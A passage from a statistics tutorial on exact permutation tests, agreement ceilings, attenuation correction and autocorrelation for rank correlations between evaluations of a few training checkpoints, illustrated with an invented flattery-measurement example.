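| 7 | 5,040 | 0.00040 | 3 of 21 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 5 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.031 |

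The last column is also the actual false-alarm rate of a test at the 0.05 level. The rate is below 5% because the p-value can take only certain values. With six checkpoints, it jumps from 0.017 for one discordant pair to 0.056 for two.

A one-sided test counts only orderings that match at least as well as the observed one, not the reversed ones, which halves the p-value. With five to eight checkpoints, the rankings can then have one more discordant pair and still pass, and with four checkpoints, a perfect match passes with a p-value of 0.042. A one-sided test is reasonable for a developer validating a prompt test, since only positive agreement would support the prompt test. *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a guide from the scientific Python library SciPy, describes the one-sided test for researchers who predicted the direction before the experiment. If the developer picks the direction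 after seeing the scores, the true false-alarm rate is twice the one-sided rate.

### The p-values of the invented example

The rankings from the prompt test and the labelled conversations have two discordant pairs. Of the 720 possible orderings of six checkpoints, 1 has no discordant pairs, 5 have one and 14 have two, so 20 orderings agree at least as well as the observed one. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 40/720, or 0.056.

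For rho, the developer adds up the squared rank differences in each ordering instead of counting discordant pairs. The observed sum is 4, and 12 of the 720 orderings have a sum of 4 or less, which gives a two-sided p-value of 24/720, or 0.033. The same data are therefore significant at the 0.05 level with rho but not with tau.

The gap comes from eight orderings in which one checkpoint is two places out of position. Each has two discordant pairs, so it ties with the observed result under tau. Its squared rank differences add up to 6, so it is worse than the observed result under rho. A developer who calculates both coefficients but reports only rho would hide that the result depends on which one is used. The developer should therefore choose the coefficient, the threshold and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided before seeing the scores.

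With six untied checkpoints, trying both coefficients doesn't push the false-alarm rate above 5%. Rho is significant whenever tau is, so the rate is rho's own 3.3%. Other choices raise the rate more. Suppose the developer may leave out any one checkpoint after seeing the scores, perhaps because it was hard to test. For 52 of the 720 possible orderings, dropping one checkpoint leaves five whose rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed. The developer would then report a p-value of 0.017 for a result that occurs by chance 7.2% of the time.

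### Approximations and software defaults

Much statistical software replaces the list of orderings with a smooth curve. For tau, the usual approximation is a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance

variance of tau = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

For rho, the software calculates

t = rho × √((n − 2)/(1 − rho²))

and compares it with Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Both curves work well for large samples but poorly for a handful of checkpoints.

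| Result | Exact two-sided p | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| tau = 1, four checkpoints | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| rho = 0.90, five checkpoints | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| tau = 0.73, six checkpoints (invented data) | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| rho = 0.89, six checkpoints (invented data) | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The approximate p-value is too small in every row, and in three of the four it falls below 0.05 when the exact value is above it. When two rankings match perfectly, the formula for t divides by zero and software reports a p-value of 0, although two unrelated rankings of six checkpoints match perfectly once in 720 times.

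Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) reported p-values that show this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, a study of what happens when researchers choose a model's training settings using the same data they later use to score it. On each of five datasets, they ranked eight models twice, once with settings chosen this way and once with settings chosen on separate data. The two rankings were identical on three datasets and differed by one swap of neighbours on the other two. For the identical rankings, they give a p-value of about 0 for rho and 0.00005 for tau, but the exact value is 0.00005 for both. For the swap, they give 0.000033 for rho and 0.0004 for tau, but the exact value is 0.0004 for both. Eight models cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.000033.

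Sheahan and Carroll report a p-value of about 5 in 10 million for eleven models, which also matches the t approximation. The exact p-value, found by counting the orderings, is about 6 in a million. The conclusions of both studies stay the same because the exact values are tiny too, but with six checkpoints an error of this kind can change the conclusion.

The default method for computing a p-value differs between programs and coefficients. SciPy's documentation warns that its default p-value for rho is an approximation that is accurate only above 500 observations. In its six-point example, the default gives 0.072 and the exact test gives 0.103. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting test scores, describes the approximation as reliable from a few dozen points. Both thresholds are far above eight checkpoints.

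For tau, R computes an exact p-value if there are fewer than 50 items and no ties (R Documentation, *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*). The documentation's example compares the lightness of nine lots of canned tuna with consumers' ratings. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.060, and the normal approximation gives 0.048. For rho, the CRAN add-on package *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test* uses the exact distribution for up to 22 items.

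### How ties change the exact test

The table of counts applies only when no two checkpoints have the same score. If there are ties, the developer keeps the tied scores, assigns them to the checkpoints in every possible way and recalculates the coefficient each time. Only one source's scores need shuffling, because shuffling both gives the same p-value with far more work. For five items, *resampling tutorial 2c* shows that 120 orderings give the same p-value as 14,400.

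Suppose four of the 2,400 labels had been different, so that C2 and C3 each had 42 flattering conversations instead of 44 and 40. The two would be tied in source B, leaving 13 concordant pairs and one discordant, and tau-b would be 0.83. Swapping the tied checkpoints changes nothing, so there are only 360 distinct orderings. Five of them match at least as well, so the two-sided p-value would be 10/360, or 0.028, half its original value.

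Software often switches to an approximation when it finds ties. SciPy's *Kendall's tau test* gives an example with seven liver samples and one tied pair in each measurement. The default approximation gives a p-value of 0.091, while shuffling gives 0.122. The R package described in R Documentation's *Kendall rank correlation* also uses a normal approximation when there are ties. A developer with tied scores should therefore calculate the p-value by shuffling.

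The same method works when many items share a level. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of models for skin-lesion images. Five checkpoints were at one level of an experimental setting, five at a second and three at a third. There are 72,072 distinct ways to assign these levels to the checkpoints, and the researchers calculated their p-values from all of them.

Shuffling also works when the developer counts unresolved pairs as ties. The developer relabels the checkpoints in source B and recounts which resolved pairs match. Under Tukey's threshold, the invented example has two concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so gamma is 1. But 204 of the 720 relabelings give at least two more concordant pairs than discordant ones, or the reverse, so the p-value is 0.28.

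### An audit with four variants and three seeds

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) compared rankings of only four items. The items were variants of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features that researchers try to interpret. The variants differed in one setting. Chanin trained each one with three seeds and scored the results on 34 measures from a standard set of tests. For each measure, he ranked the variants within each seed and averaged rho over the three pairs of seeds. If a measure reliably separates the variants, the seeds should give similar rankings.

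With four variants, rho can take only 11 values per pair of seeds. The average rho was negative for 15 of the 34 measures. Chanin calculated that random rankings would give an average below zero about 55% of the time, and −0.33 or lower about 27% of the time. He therefore interprets the negative averages as a lack of any consistent ranking, rather than as evidence that the seeds contradict each other.

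High averages are more informative. If we fix one seed's ranking, the other two can combine in 24 × 24 = 576 ways. Of these, 19 (3.3%) give an average rho of 0.73 or more, so we would expect about one of the 34 measures to reach that by chance, but eight did. Four of the eight had an average of 1, which has a probability of 1 in 576 for each measure. Some of these four measure nearly the same thing, so they are not four independent successes.

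Chanin applied the same check to the winners. For nine of the 34 measures, each seed put a different variant first, so a researcher with one seed would have picked a winner mostly by luck. Random rankings would produce this result 38% of the time, or for about 13 measures, so nine is no more than expected by chance. Chanin presents the count only as an illustration.

He is less cautious elsewhere, describing two settings of one test as in stark disagreement because their rankings of the four variants had a rho of −0.4. Nine of the 24 possible orderings give a rho of −0.4 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much about 38% of the time.

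### Testing many behaviours

A developer rarely measures only flattery. Suppose the two sources cover 20 behaviours and are unrelated on all of them. If the behaviours are independent of each other, the chance that at least one passes at the 0.05 level with six checkpoints is

1 − (1 − 0.0167)^20 = 29%

for tau, and 49% for rho. With eight checkpoints, the chance for tau rises to 47%, because its false-alarm rate for a single behaviour is closer to 5%.

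Even a perfect match between two rankings of a handful of checkpoints may not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. With 20 behaviours, the corrected threshold is 0.0025, but the lowest possible p-value for six checkpoints is 0.0028. With n checkpoints, a perfect match can be significant only if at most n!/40 behaviours are tested, which is 3 for five checkpoints, 18 for six, 126 for seven and 1,008 for eight. A developer with few checkpoints should therefore name one or two main behaviours in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

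Behaviours are seldom independent, since a checkpoint that flatters more may also apologise more. A shuffle can take this into account:

1. Relabel the checkpoints in source B in the same way for all behaviours.
2. Record the highest tau among them.
3. Repeat this for every relabeling.

The corrected one-sided p-value for a behaviour is the share of relabelings whose highest tau is at least as high as that behaviour's tau.

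Papers differ in how they handle multiple tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* corrects for all 16 hypotheses it tests, while *Decodable but Not Accessible* reports uncorrected p-values and relies on whether separate analyses agree. The second approach is easier to defend if readers can see every test, including the ones that failed.

Measuring more behaviours also doesn't make up for having few checkpoints. Sheahan and Carroll's mean rho of 0.57 is averaged over 18 categories, but all 18 rank the same five models. Five models can be relabeled in only 120 ways, so a test of the mean that relabels whole models can't give a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008, however many categories there are.

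### Combining independent runs

Training the model again with a new seed increases the number of possible orderings. The developer counts the discordant pairs within each run, adds them up and compares the total with the totals from every combination of orderings, one per run. Two runs of six checkpoints have 720 × 720 = 518,400 combinations. To find how many combinations give each total, the developer multiplies two polynomials, one per run, in which the coefficient of x^k is the number of orderings with k discordant pairs.

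In the invented example, suppose a second run has four discordant pairs. Its tau is 0.47 and its p-value is 0.27, which is weak evidence on its own. Together the two runs have six discordant pairs out of 30. Of the 518,400 possible combinations of orderings, 5,393 have six or fewer discordant pairs, so the combined two-sided p-value is 0.021.

| Design | Pairs within runs | Most discordant pairs with p below 0.05 | Combined tau |
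|---|---|---|---|
| One run of four checkpoints | 6 | none possible | – |
| Two runs of four | 12 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Three runs of four | 18 | 3 | 0.67 |
| One run of six | 15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Two runs of six | 30 | 7 | 0.53 |

The shuffling has to stay within each run, because ranking all 12 checkpoints together could make differences between the runs look like agreement about the stages. The runs must also provide separate evidence. If the training recipe produces the same order of stages each time, a lucky match in the first run will repeat in the second.

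For rho, or for runs with ties, the list of combinations can become too long. The developer can then draw random shuffles instead. If b of B shuffles match at least as well as the observed result,

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) uses this correction to test whether a model was trained on a given dataset. Without the correction, the p-value could be 0 just because the developer drew too few shuffles.

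### What rejecting "no relation" establishes

A small p-value means that a match this close would be rare if every ordering were equally likely. Within a single run, the orderings are often not equally likely because scores drift over time, so two unrelated scores can line up. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) proves that exact rank tests don't protect against this.

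Even where the condition holds, the two rankings may be only loosely related. Suppose two sources both rank C4, C5 and C6 as more flattering than C1, C2 and C3, but order the checkpoints within each group at random. Their average tau is 0.60, and the rankings pass the two-sided test in 14% of cases with tau and 25% with rho. A pass therefore doesn't show that any particular pair of neighbours is in the right order.

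A large p-value is not evidence that the sources are unrelated. In the same example, the relation is real, but the test with tau misses it 86% of the time. With four checkpoints, the two-sided test cannot detect any relation, even a perfect one.

The p-value is also not the probability that the sources are unrelated, which depends on how likely that was before the test. Suppose a developer tries 100 prompt tests on six checkpoints, and only ten of them track the behaviour. If four of those ten pass, and tau's false-alarm rate is 1.7%, about 1.5 of the other 90 will pass by chance. More than a quarter of the passing tests would then be useless, even though each has a p-value of 0.017 or less.

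## Working out how much agreement the noise allows

A permutation test compares the observed tau with the values expected from two unrelated rankings. To judge whether the tau is low, the developer needs to compare it instead with the values expected if the true order of the checkpoints were the same in both sources. These values would usually be below 1, because noise puts some pairs in the wrong order in one source but not in the other. Their average is called the agreement ceiling.

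### From one pair to an expected tau

As before, a source puts two checkpoints in the right order with probability Φ(true gap / standard error of the difference). If the true gap is d and each score has an independent error with standard error s, this becomes

p = Φ(d / (s√2))

A correctly ordered pair adds 1 to the concordant minus discordant count, and a wrongly ordered pair subtracts 1. On average, the pair therefore contributes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and

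expected tau with the true order = average of (2p − 1) over all pairs

Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2007), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, derived this result for long lists of objects, such as genes that might predict whether a cancer patient survives. What they call tau is the share of concordant pairs, or decision accuracy. If the true scores are normally distributed too, their formula becomes

share of concordant pairs = 1/2 + arctan(spread of true scores / noise)/π

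where both the spread and the noise are standard deviations. When the two are equal, the noisy ranking has 75% of pairs in the right order, which is a tau of 0.50. When the spread is three times the noise, the share is 90% and tau is 0.80.

A comparison of two sources has noise on both sides. If their errors are independent, a pair is concordant when both sources have it right or both have it wrong. The probability of this is p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B). Subtracting the probability that exactly one source is wrong leaves (2p_A − 1) × (2p_B − 1), so

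agreement ceiling = average of (2p_A − 1) × (2p_B − 1) over all pairs

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning methods on tables that contain text, proves this in its appendix for two tests of the same size, where the two factors are equal.

The standard error s should include every kind of noise that is relevant to the developer's claim. If the checkpoints answer the same prompts, the paired standard error of the difference replaces s√2.

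### Six evenly spaced checkpoints

The table applies the formulas to six checkpoints whose true scores are evenly spaced and in the same order in both sources. Both sources have the same noise.

| Gap between neighbours, in standard errors of one score | Chance that one source orders two neighbours correctly | Expected tau with the true order | Agreement ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
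| 1 | 76% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the five pairs of neighbouring checkpoints contribute 0.27 each on average, the four pairs two steps apart 0.71, the three pairs three steps apart 0.93, and the remaining three almost 1. The total is 9.98, and dividing by the 15 pairs gives 0.67. Nearly all of the lost agreement comes from checkpoints one or two steps apart.

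The noisier source limits what the developer can gain by improving the other one. Starting from the second row, using four times as many prompts in both sources would halve the noise and raise the ceiling from 0.67 to 0.90. Doing so in only one source would raise it to 0.76, and even removing all the noise from that source would raise it only to 0.79. A developer with thousands of test prompts and a few hundred labelled conversations should therefore spend any additional time labelling more conversations.

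### The ceiling in the invented example

To find the ceiling for real data, the developer needs the true gaps, but noise spreads the scores out, so the measured gaps are too large on average. Zuk and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores.

In source A of the invented example, the six measured rates have a variance of 41.5 squared percentage points. Their squared standard errors average 3.8, which leaves 37.7 for real differences between checkpoints. In source B, the variance is 12.7 and the squared standard errors average 2.7, which leaves 9.9. If the six checkpoints were evenly spaced with these real variances, neighboring checkpoints would be 3.3 points apart in source A, or about 1.7 standard errors, and 1.7 points apart in source B, or about 1.0 standard error. The ceiling on agreement is then 0.75. Allowing for the shared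 prompts in source A, with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, raises it to 0.78.

The observed tau of 0.73 is thus about what we would expect if the two sources had the same true order. Noise alone could explain the two discordant pairs, although this doesn't prove that the true orders match.

### What a low tau can show

The ceiling is an average, and a single comparison can fall well above or below it. For six evenly spaced checkpoints one standard error apart, the ceiling is 0.67 and tau has a standard deviation of about 0.2 around it, so an observed tau of 0.33 would be only mildly surprising even if the true orders were identical. With a spacing of two standard errors, the ceiling is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a tau of 0.33 would be strong evidence that the true orders differ.

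The same tau can thus be uninformative in one study and evidence against agreement in another, and neither the coefficient nor its p-value is enough to distinguish the two cases. With six checkpoints spaced one standard error apart, two sources with identical true orders would usually produce a tau below the 0.87 needed for significance at the 0.05 level in a two-sided permutation test.

Noise also hides small disagreements. Suppose the true orders differ only in that source B swaps C2 and C3. Without noise, the swap would lower tau from 1 to 0.87. With checkpoints one standard error apart, the swap lowers the expected tau only from 0.67 to 0.61, a change far smaller than the spread of tau in a single comparison. If the decision depends on the order of neighbouring checkpoints, the developer has to reduce the noise for those pairs, since no calculation on the existing scores can recover it.

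Tau can also exceed the ceiling by chance or because the two sources share errors, for example from the same grading model. Shared errors increase tau without any real agreement about flattery, and the ceiling formula doesn't account for them.

### Why closely spaced checkpoints agree less

The choice of checkpoints changes the ceiling even when the noise stays the same. Suppose flattery rises steadily by five standard errors over a stretch of training. The ceiling is 0.90 with three evenly spaced checkpoints, 0.67 with six, and 0.58 with eleven. A developer who adds checkpoints within the same stretch should therefore expect tau to fall, but three checkpoints are too few for a permutation test.

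Researchers who compare benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, have found the same effect. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, analysed dozens of benchmarks with results up to January 2024. They calculated tau between Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and each of three other benchmarks. Tau varied depending on whether they included the top 5, top 10 or top 15 models in the Arena. Two benchmarks often agreed well over a wide range of models but poorly over the few best ones.

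To check that the cause was the closeness of the models and not just their number, they also compared subsets drawn at random with subsets of models next to each other in the ranking. For the same number of models, neighbouring models gave a lower average tau, and the difference grew as the subsets got smaller.

The ceiling formula explains the pattern. Every pair is equally likely to enter a random subset, so the average tau over random subsets equals the tau of the full set. A group of neighbouring checkpoints contains only small gaps, so its ceiling is lower. In the example with a spacing of one standard error, the ceiling is 0.42 for any three consecutive checkpoints and 0.67 for all six. Two benchmarks that measure slightly different skills will also disagree most about models of similar quality, so noise isn't the only possible reason for the pattern.

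Tau also varied more between random subsets of models when the subsets were small, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random, and reporting separate results for different-sized groups of neighbouring models. A developer with six checkpoints can't use ten models, but can apply the idea behind the separate results by reporting the gaps between checkpoints, in standard errors, alongside tau.

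They also propose counting a new benchmark as agreeing with the reference if its correlation with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This accounts for the difficulty of the comparison without a noise model. However, it needs many other benchmarks, and if all of them are noisy, a benchmark that matches the reference poorly can pass. The agreement ceiling needs only the two sources, but it depends on assumptions about their errors.

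### Measuring the ceiling by splitting the data

A developer can also estimate how much noise lowers tau without assuming normal errors. For source A, the developer splits the 400 prompts at random into two halves, ranks the checkpoints with each half and calculates tau between the two rankings. The average tau over many splits estimates how well two separate tests of 200 prompts would agree.

The full test of 400 prompts has less noise than either half, so its ceiling is higher. If the average agreement between halves is 0.67, six evenly spaced checkpoints would be about one standard error apart in each half. In the full test they would be 1.4 standard errors apart, and the ceiling on agreement between two such tests would be 0.80. Splitting the test doesn't detect noise that both halves share, such as a grader's systematic mistakes.

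The size of the samples has to match for such a comparison to be fair. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark collections for questions relevant to a particular use. To see whether the questions it finds rank models in the same way as an established test for that use, they ranked eight models with both and calculated two values of tau:

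1. For the observed agreement, they drew a random sample from the established test, with as many questions as the tool had found, and compared its ranking with the ranking from the tool's questions.
2. For the ceiling, they drew a sample of the same size from the established test and compared its ranking with the ranking from that whole test.

They averaged each value over 50 random samples, then subtracted the observed agreement from the ceiling to get the disagreement that sample size can't explain. This gap was small for some uses and large for others, including some where the order was partly reversed. For questions about the Hindu religion, models near the top on a multiple-choice test could rank near the bottom on questions that ask for the most likely continuation of a text. People had judged the retrieved questions relevant on average, so sharing a topic wasn't enough to give the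 same ranking.

Diddee and colleagues' ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because it compares a small sample with the whole test, which has less noise and contains the sample, while the observed value compares two small samples. With evenly spaced checkpoints one standard error apart, the first comparison gives a correlation of about 0.79 and the second about 0.67. A difference of 0.12 could therefore appear even if both sets of questions measured the same thing. As a check, Diddee and colleagues also calculated correlations between samples of equal size, which is the better version for a developer to copy.

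*STRABLE* tests whether 108 data tables are enough to rank machine-learning methods reliably. It divides the tables into sets that don't overlap and compares the rankings they produce. Such sets can contain at most 54 tables, so it fits a curve based on the formula for expected tau and extends it to 108.

| Comparison | Expected tau | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of 54 tables | 0.86 | 7% |
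| Two separate sets of 108 tables (extrapolated) | 0.90 | 5% |
| One set of 108 tables and the true order (estimated) | 0.93 | 3.5% |

The last row uses a further step in the derivation. Two equally noisy rankings have between one and two times as many discordant pairs with each other as either has with the true order. The factor approaches 2 when all pairs are well separated and 1 when they are nearly tied, and the researchers measured about 1.41 on their data. In the table of six evenly spaced checkpoints, it rises from 1.4 to about 1.8 as the spacing grows from half a standard error to two. Agreement between two equally noisy sources therefore understates how close each is to the true order, as long as both measure the same thing.

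The basic derivation assumes that every method's errors are independent and equally large. A second version gives each pair of methods its own noise, because one method may do well on some kinds of table and badly on others. A pair with a large true gap can then still be hard to order. Similarly, if checkpoint C4 flatters mainly about writing and C5 mainly about health, the measured gap between them will depend heavily on the mix of prompts, even if one has a clearly higher rate overall. Calculating the standard error of each difference from the per-prompt results accounts for this.

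The derivation also shows that, as a test grows, the pair with the smallest gap eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining disagreement. Finding only the best method can take far less data, because it depends on the gap between the top two. By the paper's approximate bounds, the data needed falls by the square of the ratio between that gap and the smallest one. If source A's measured gaps were the true ones, finding the most flattering checkpoint would depend on the 8-point gap between C5 and C6, while ordering all six would depend on 1-point gaps and need about 64 times as many prompts.

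*STRABLE* gives two examples of low agreement that noise doesn't explain. The researchers ranked the methods on the tables from each field, such as education or food, and compared each ranking with the one from all 108 tables. To see how low tau could fall just from using fewer tables, they also drew 200 random sets of the same size for each field. The six food tables had a tau of 0.27, below the 95% range of the random sets. Education's tau of 0.54 was at the edge of its range, and the other six fields were inside theirs.

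They also compared the ranking from the third of the tables with the most words per cell to the ranking from the third with the fewest, and tau was only 0.09. By their formula, two random sets of 27 tables should agree at about 0.8. So text length really changes which methods work best, and more tables of the same kinds would not make the two rankings agree.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

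Instead of comparing the observed agreement with a ceiling, researchers in many fields try to remove the effect of noise. The usual method starts from reliability, the share of the variance between scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + noise variance)

In the invented example, the reliability is 37.7/41.5, or 0.91, for source A and 9.9/12.7, or 0.78, for source B. If the errors of the two sources are independent, noise reduces the ordinary correlation between their scores to

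observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for attenuation reverses this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the invented example, the ordinary correlation between the two columns of percentages is 0.87 and the square root is 0.84. The corrected correlation is therefore 1.03, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

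The formula is right, but the developer has only estimates of the three quantities in it. If the true correlation is close to 1, a small error in one estimate can push the result above 1.

The correction also doesn't work for tau. If scores are normally distributed with an ordinary correlation of r, the expected tau is (2/π) × arcsin(r). Suppose two sources measure the same true scores, each with a reliability of 0.8. Their expected correlation is 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 correctly gives 1. But their expected tau is 0.59, and dividing that by 0.8 gives 0.74, as if the true orders differed. Spearman's rho is much closer to the ordinary correlation, so the correction would give about 0.98 in large samples.

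For tau, the developer can put the reliabilities into the arcsine formula and get a ceiling:

agreement ceiling = (2/π) × arcsin(√(reliability of A × reliability of B))

This gives 0.64 for the invented example, compared with 0.75 for evenly spaced checkpoints. The first figure is lower because scores drawn from a normal distribution often lie close together. Even spacing is the better assumption for checkpoints saved at regular intervals during a steady rise. If the behaviour changes in one jump and is flat before and after it, neither assumption fits well, and the developer should use the pair formula with a plausible set of gaps.

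### When the correction gives impossible values

Li and Ni show that results above 1 are common in practice. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and two scores for how hard each training image is for a network to learn. One score measures the size of the prediction error early in training, and the other measures how much the predicted probability of the right class moves during training. They averaged each score over two training seeds, then correlated the two scores within each class, over about 500 images. They estimated the reliabilities from how much the scores differed between the two seeds.

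After Spearman's correction, the correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes. The most extreme value had a magnitude of about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero produces a huge result. A few were negative, which can happen when results for the same image vary more across seeds than the differences between images would lead one to expect.

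Using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve the problem. Li and Ni prove that the average squared error of the correction is still infinite, even counting only the cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive. This happens because an estimated reliability can fall just above zero. An estimate between 0.001 and 0.01 is about a tenth as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1, but it makes the squared result about ten times as large. Each further tenfold step towards zero therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many steps.

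Despite the proof, the correction can work with many images and a reliability well above zero, because a reliability estimate near zero is then so rare that it hardly matters. The danger is greatest with few items and low reliability. Cutting off results at 1 and −1 makes the error finite, but the results can still be less accurate than the uncorrected correlation. In a simulation with 50 items and a reliability of 0.2, the cut-off version had an average squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

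Li and Ni propose a gated version that corrects only when the data support it:

1. Estimate each source's reliability from repeated measurements.
2. Test whether each reliability is above zero, at the 10% level.
3. If either test fails, report the uncorrected correlation and state that no correction was possible.
4. If both pass, divide by the square root of the product of the upper confidence limits of the two reliabilities, and cut off the result at 1 and −1.

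The upper limits are larger than the estimates, so this version tends to correct too little. With 500 simulated items, it reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 items, it made no correction in 87% of runs, and its error was the same as without correction. It therefore protects against absurd results but often leaves most of the noise uncorrected. When the true correlation was 0.8 instead of 0.4, its squared error was 0.42, compared with 0.43 without correction. Another method, which sets a minimum reliability by simulation, had an error of 0.29 in that case but did worse in most other low-reliability settings.

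Their work on the images also shows that correlated errors can raise the corrected correlation. The errors of the two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run, and in a simulation with a similar value, this raised the corrected correlation by about 0.15. They avoided the problem by taking the two scores from different seeds. The gated correction then raised the correlation on all 50,000 images from 0.64 to 0.88. Two evidence sources that share prompts or a grader have the same problem, and the developer has to remove the shared part before applying the correction.

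### Why six checkpoints are too few

Reliability compares the noise with the spread between checkpoints, and six checkpoints give only a rough idea of that spread. Li and Ni use an exact result for how much an estimated reliability varies. It assumes that the true scores and the errors are normally distributed and that every item has the same noise. If N is the number of items and K the number of repeated measurements of each,

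(1 − estimated reliability) / (1 − true reliability)

follows an F distribution with N(K − 1) and N − 1 degrees of freedom. The F distribution describes the ratio of two variance estimates, and it is wide when either of them rests on few data.

Suppose the true reliability is 0.8 and the developer measures each of six checkpoints twice. In 95% of such studies, the estimate would lie between −0.40 and 0.97. It would be zero or negative in about one study in 20. With 30 checkpoints, the 95% range would be 0.58 to 0.90.

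Using more prompts doesn't solve this, because even if the developer knew the noise variance exactly, the estimate from six checkpoints would still range from −0.20 to 0.92. In the invented example, the same calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.76 to 0.98 for the reliability of source A and 0.45 to 0.96 for source B. These intervals treat the six checkpoints as random draws from a larger population, which is only an approximation for checkpoints from a single run.

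The gated correction would be safe here but nearly useless. With six checkpoints measured twice, an estimated reliability has to exceed 0.68 to pass the test. If both estimates are 0.8, their upper limits are 0.94, so the method raises the correlation by 6%, while Spearman's formula would raise it by 25%. The increase can't exceed about 10%, whatever the two estimates are.

A developer with few checkpoints should therefore leave the observed tau as it is and calculate the ceiling for a range of plausible gaps. In the invented example, the interval for source B's reliability alone gives ceilings from 0.44 to 0.77 with the arcsine formula. The observed 0.73 is compatible with identical true orders throughout this range. A tau of 0.20 would be harder to interpret, because it would suggest a real disagreement if the ceiling were 0.77 but could easily be noise if the ceiling were 0.44.

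## Separating real agreement from a shared trend over training

The tau of 0.73 in the invented example is close to the agreement ceiling, but that doesn't show that both sources measure flattery. The ceiling formula assumes only that the true order of the checkpoints is the same in both sources. If source B measured reply length instead, and length rose as steadily as flattery, the expected tau would be just as high.

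Two unrelated behaviours can therefore agree closely. If both rise by two standard errors between neighbouring checkpoints, the expected tau over six checkpoints is 0.90, and the exact permutation test would be significant at the 0.05 level in about 85% of such cases.

A rise in both sources supports the claim that flattery rose during the run. It is only weak evidence that the prompt test measures flattery, because many other things also change during training.

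### Why the permutation test doesn't rule out a trend

The permutation test assumes that source B's scores are exchangeable, meaning that all 720 orderings of them are equally likely. Scores from checkpoints of a single run are usually not exchangeable, for two reasons. First, a behaviour may rise or fall systematically during training. Second, each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so a chance change at C3 may still be present at C4 and C5. Neighbouring checkpoints then have similar scores even without a systematic trend, a pattern called autocorrelation or persistence.

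When both scores drift over time, a small p-value therefore says little about whether the sources measure the same thing.

### Nonsense correlations

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation over the 46 years was 0.95. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.15 for unrelated quantities, so the correlation was more than six standard errors from zero, and the ordinary test put the odds against such a result at many millions to one.

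Yule traced the failure to two assumptions behind the formula: that every observation is equally likely to come from any part of the record, and that each value is independent of the one before. Neither assumption holds for a quantity that falls for decades.

He also showed that a short record can be misleading. He took two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other, whose correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to 1 or −1. For every length of stretch he tried, up to nine tenths of a cycle, the most common correlations were those furthest from the true value of zero. Six checkpoints from one run may also cover only a short stretch of a longer up-and-down movement.

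Saving more checkpoints from the same run doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, studied random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. They proved that the correlation between two long, unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In simulations with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

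### Corrections for autocorrelation

Researchers who study rivers and climate often use the Mann-Kendall test to decide whether a series has a trend. Its statistic is Kendall's tau between the values and their order in time. For source B in the invented example, tau is 0.73.

Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, show that the test can give too many false alarms even in long series. In a long series of n values with no trend,

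variance of √n × tau = 4/9 + (8/3) × (sum of the covariances between the rank of one value and the ranks of later values)

where the ranks are rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Shuffling the values destroys their relation to one another, so a permutation test uses a variance of only 4/9. Suppose the values are normally distributed, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. The true variance is then 2.9 times as large as the test assumes, and a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in about 25% of cases. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) describes a similar failure in tests of whether neighbouring values are correlated.

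Romano and Tirlea correct the test by dividing tau by an estimate of its standard deviation that allows for autocorrelation. They do this for the observed series and for each shuffled one. The corrected test is still exact for independent values, and its false-alarm rate approaches the intended level as a dependent series gets longer.

The correlation between two series needs a similar correction. Hamed (2009), in *Effect of persistence on the significance of Kendall's tau*, compared 133 years of Nile flow with unrelated stretches of a reconstructed temperature record. At the 10% level, falsely significant correlations were on average three times as common as with random series of the same length. A variance for tau that allows for persistence brought the rate back to near 10%.

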